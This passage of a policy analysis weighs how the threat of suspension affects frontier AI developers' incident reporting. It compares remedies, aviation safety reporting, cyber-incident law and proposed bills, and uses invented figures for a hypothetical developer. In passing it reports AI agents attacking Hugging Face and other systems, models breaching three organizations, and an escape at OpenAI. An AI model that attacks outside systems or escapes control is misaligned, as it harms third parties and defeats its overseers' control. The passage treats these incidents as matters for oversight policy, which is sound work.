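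The inequality leaves out several reasons to report. Managers may have a conscience or fear prison, and a hidden fault may later cause damage that the company has to pay for.

The chance of being found out also varies. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and outside researchers exposed the agents' activity on DseWiki and RubyGems. When a model attacks somebody else, the chance of discovery is probably well above 20%. A pathogen result known to a dozen employees is much easier to keep quiet. The threat of suspension should therefore mainly suppress reports of private test results, which are also the reports that could let officials act before anyone is hurt.

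Nobody has measured how much the threat of intervention reduces reporting by AI developers, since nobody can count the reports they didn't file. A month after the government lifted its order against Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations, so one suspension evidently didn't stop the company from reporting. But the three organizations could have exposed the breaches even if Anthropic hadn't.

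### What each remedy changes

The table starts from the case in which Larkfield keeps quiet and there is a 30% chance that a report would lead to suspension. Each row changes one thing by an invented amount.

| Change | Cost of reporting | Cost of hiding | Does reporting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million | $106 million | No |
| A separate recipient, or limits on the use of reports, halve the chance of suspension to 15% | $75 million | $106 million | Yes |
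| Auditors raise the chance of discovery to 30% | $150 million | $159 million | Just |
| Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery to 40% | $150 million | $212 million | Yes |
| The penalty rises to $300 million | $150 million | $160 million | Just |
| A developer that reports gets a two-week suspension costing $70 million | $21 million | $106 million | Yes |

**Immunity for prompt reports** removes a cost that the basic inequality leaves out. Suppose that a known fault also brings $80 million in lawsuits. At a 10% chance of suspension, reporting would then cost Larkfield $130 million and hiding $122 million, so it would hide the fault. If a prompt report protected it from the lawsuits, reporting would cost $50 million again.

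*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a conditional version, in which a company can get a lower penalty or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it, unless the case is serious or involves bad faith. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends combining such protection with clear triggers for a report, which would also make it harder to avoid reporting an event by defining it as something else. The advocacy group ARI proposes less protection. Its plan wouldn't penalize developers for a truthful disclosure alone, but following the rules wouldn't protect anyone from a lawsuit under state law. That seems fairer to victims, who would otherwise bear the losses because the developer had been candid.

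The U.S. House bill gives immunity to the independent assessors but not to developers that report, and it doesn't stop officials from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. None of these plans should offer immunity from suspension, since a developer could then keep a dangerous model on the market by reporting it.

An ordinary report is less likely to lead to an order if the office that receives it is separate from those that write and enforce the rules. The FRONTIER Act mostly lacks this separation. The Under Secretary who received the reports would also write the rules, and state attorneys general who opted in to receive them could sue the companies that filed them. According to Counsel Stack's copy of California's law, reports there go to the Office of Emergency Services, while the attorney general brings the penalty cases. But nothing in the law keeps the attorney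 general from seeing the reports.

Full separation would defeat the purpose of intervention, because the official who could stop Larkfield's model would never hear about the pathogen result. A law therefore needs an exception for reports of grave and imminent danger, which are the ones developers most fear filing. Separation and limits on how reports are used should help most with the reporting of near misses and small faults.

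**Auditors** and **whistleblowers** raise the chance of discovery. If ten employees know about a fault and each has a 2% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the total rises to about 40%. (This assumes that they decide independently, which colleagues in one office may not.)

Company contracts can discourage employees from reporting problems. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. SB 53 now requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and brief directors every quarter. The June draft of the federal bill would have protected whistleblowers across the industry, but its sponsors removed those protections in July. Restoring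 them would cost the government almost nothing.

Rewarding whistleblowers could also help. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases and has paid out more than $2 billion. If fines were capped at $1 million a day, a Larkfield employee who reported a month of concealment could earn at most $9 million at the same rates, which is still a lot of money for one person.

A modest increase in the penalty does little to encourage reporting, because the penalty is small compared with the cost of suspension. At a 30% chance of suspension, Larkfield would report only if the penalty exceeded $250 million, more than eight times the original figure.

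The most effective change in the table is a shorter suspension for developers that report. Officials could promise honest developers a retest within two weeks and keep long suspensions for companies that hid something. Reporting would then cost Larkfield $70 million even if a suspension were certain, which is less than hiding would cost.

### Aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place, but United had warned only its own pilots.

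The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can ground aircraft, set up a program in 1975 to collect reports of near misses. Pilots didn't trust the agency with their mistakes. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the collection as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days and has a clean record for the past five years.

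The US aviation reporting system combines immunity, a recipient separate from the regulator and limits on how reports can be used. It now receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year and has received more than two million since 1976. Airlines must still notify investigators of accidents and serious incidents, and the FAA can still ground a plane. The EU's approach is similar. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes EU aviation regulation as combining mandatory and voluntary reports with the removal of names and a "just culture", in which people aren't punished for honest mistakes but can be for gross negligence.

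So a reporting system can work well even when the government has the power to stop the product. Aviation is an easier case than AI, though, because the people who report to NASA are mostly pilots and other workers who risk losing a license, and their reports seldom threaten an airliner worth billions to its maker.

Manufacturers have behaved differently. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, though a jury acquitted the one pilot whom prosecutors charged. A full account of the software could have led the FAA to require expensive simulator training. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, and the FAA then grounded the plane for 20 months, which cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Larkfield's position is much closer to Boeing's than to a pilot's.

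Having plenty of reports doesn't guarantee action either. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that in the previous three years or so, planes and helicopters there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, and much closer 85 times. The FAA had the data but hadn't moved the helicopter route.

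Removing names from reports would also work less well for AI than for aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train the largest models. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that detailed categories can identify a rare case, while vague ones hide important differences. Kolt and colleagues would give anonymous versions of reports to other developers and outside experts, and named versions to government offices that can keep them secure.

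### Cyber-incident law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives companies stronger incentives to report than most American reporting laws do. Companies that run important infrastructure must report a serious cyberattack to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and a ransom payment within 24. In return, regulators generally may not base an enforcement case on information they got solely from the report. Courts can't admit the report as evidence, and the public can't get it through a public records request.

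A company that stays silent loses this protection. CISA can ask it questions and, if the answers are inadequate, issue a subpoena. The agency can then pass what it learns from the subpoena to regulators and prosecutors. This makes staying silent riskier without imposing a large fine, and a frontier AI law could copy the approach almost unchanged.

The main failure so far is delay. CISA proposed the detailed rules in April 2024 and expected them to cover about 316,000 organizations. It missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final version, so three and a half years after the Act passed, companies still didn't have to report under it.

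The FBI secretly infiltrated the ransomware group Hive for seven months, until January 2023, and found that only about 20% of its victims had reported to law enforcement. The victims had no duty to report, and they had no product for the government to suspend. Those who didn't report presumably feared embarrassment, lawsuits or lost time. Giving up the power to halt AI models therefore wouldn't by itself produce full reporting.

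Immunity from lawsuits hasn't been enough to keep companies reporting either. A 2015 law gave companies this immunity when they shared technical signs of a cyberattack with the government. According to Homeland Security's inspector general, the number of these signs that organizations shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one large contributor stopped. Reporting takes work, and companies often stop when they get nothing useful back.

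### The Cyber Safety Review Board

An investigator with no power to punish may learn things that a regulator can't. The US National Transportation Safety Board has worked this way since 1967. It can subpoena evidence and recommend changes, but it can't ground a plane, and nobody may use its conclusions in a lawsuit for damages.

In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security created the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, with members from government and industry. Its best-known report, published in April 2024, examined how Chinese hackers had read senior American officials' email through Microsoft's systems. The board concluded that the attack was preventable. It also found that Microsoft had published a mistaken account of the likely cause and corrected it six months later, only after repeated questions from the board.

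But the board was created by executive order and had no subpoena power, so it depended on the goodwill of both the companies and the department. In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members by memo while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American phone companies. The investigation ended without a report, and the department had not revived the board by the summer of 2026.

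A body of this kind for AI would need a statute and a budget. A president could still replace its members, but the office, its duties and its subpoena power would remain. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within 90 days, inside the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The board would have a legal basis, but it would sit in the same department as the official who could suspend models under the FRONTIER Act, so developers might treat it more like the FAA than like NASA.

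In November, according to Lau and colleagues, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to look into the causes of AI incidents through its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community, but as an informal group it can't compel developers to answer its questions.

### The fear that officials will misuse their power

Developers may also withhold information because they don't trust the people who read the reports. An official could use a confidential report to punish a company for its politics, help a rival or win a public fight. This fear is plausible. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses, and the warning that led to the Fable 5 order came from Amazon, which develops competing models. Even ARI, which wants the government to have the power to halt models, complains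 that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria".

The FRONTIER Act would give the emergency power to the Commerce Secretary, currently Howard Lutnick. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his decisions about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that his department had investigated for suspected chip smuggling. The inquiry hasn't established that they did, and a department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. Still, a developer that competes with a well-connected company would have to consider the possibility of such influence before reporting candidly.

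Members of Congress could misuse reports too. Democrats have promised many subpoenas when they take over in January, and their agenda includes how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Hearings can improve a bad law, but a developer that expects its report to come up in a televised hearing will involve its lawyers in writing it.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill limits access to incident reports to staff with a specific need to know, but it doesn't limit what those staff may do with them. The cyber-incident law is better on this point because it lists the purposes for which the government may use a report. The House bill also exempts the assessors' reports from public-records requests, but not the incident reports, which would depend on the general exemption for confidential business information for protection.

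The bill's safeguards against misuse of the orders include the written finding, time limits and exclusive federal route in Section 8. The Secretary would also have to report to congressional committees twice a year on every order and how each hearing and lawsuit ended. These safeguards would expose an official who suspended a company unfairly, but they would do little about one who spared a friend, because the committees wouldn't learn of orders the Secretary chose not to issue.

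ARI proposes a tighter limit. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A 72-hour order would cost Larkfield $15 million in revenue, compared with $225 million for the 45 days that the FRONTIER Act allows. If the government sought an extension, the order would stay in force while the court decided, so the cost could be higher. But an official with a weak case would have to defend it within days, which should deter misuse more than a report to Congress months later. The limit would also reduce the expected cost of reporting honestly, so it would help with underreporting as well as misuse.

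Safeguards of this kind don't cover private requests. If an official asks Larkfield by phone to delay a release, and Larkfield agrees because it fears something worse, a judge has no order to review.

### Who wants what

Developers moved a long way in 2026. Anthropic, which had argued for disclosure without fixed standards in 2025, now has a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model. OpenAI opposed SB 53 and then, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, asked California to strengthen it. Google has published a plan for federal legislation as well. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

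A developer can want a slower pace without wanting an official to have the power to stop its model. Nine months before Musk agreed with Amodei, his company xAI sued California over a law that only required it to disclose its training data. The developers also have commercial reasons for their new positions. If a halt binds every company, careful developers don't fall behind their competitors, and a fixed procedure with a judge is easier to plan for than a sudden order by phone.

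President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. WLRN reports that he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and said strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought Congress shouldn't rush. Trump's public position is close to supporting only voluntary disclosure, although his administration is the only one that has forced a frontier model off the market.

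U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, has put reporting and intervention in separate bills. He sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, and he has also introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act, which he describes as an early warning for policymakers. According to PYMNTS, a trade publication, developers would report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, and the department would tell Congress about the most serious within 48 hours. The bill would let the department work with other agencies to "receive, analyze, and act upon" the reports. If Congress passed both bills, a developer would have to consider that a report under one could lead to an order under the other.

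The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want one law to serve both transparency and intervention, and some of them expect more openness than it would provide. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin says that an escape like the one at OpenAI shouldn't stay "behind closed doors". But under the bill, the developer's report on such an escape would be confidential. Congress and the president would get only anonymous, combined figures once a year, starting in 2028.

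Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and takes no corporate donations, supports the bill because it would create a licensed system of outside assessors. Leadership Now Project, the business leaders' group that wants both reporting and a power to halt, would add liability rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and permanently ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance.

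ARI credits the FRONTIER Act for its power to halt a model, but objects that developers would still weigh a risky model's benefits against its dangers themselves and make the initial decision on whether to release it. They have a strong incentive to find that the benefits are larger. Under ARI's own plan, the government would set minimum standards and examine every large developer from the start, so officials would depend less on what a company chose to tell them.
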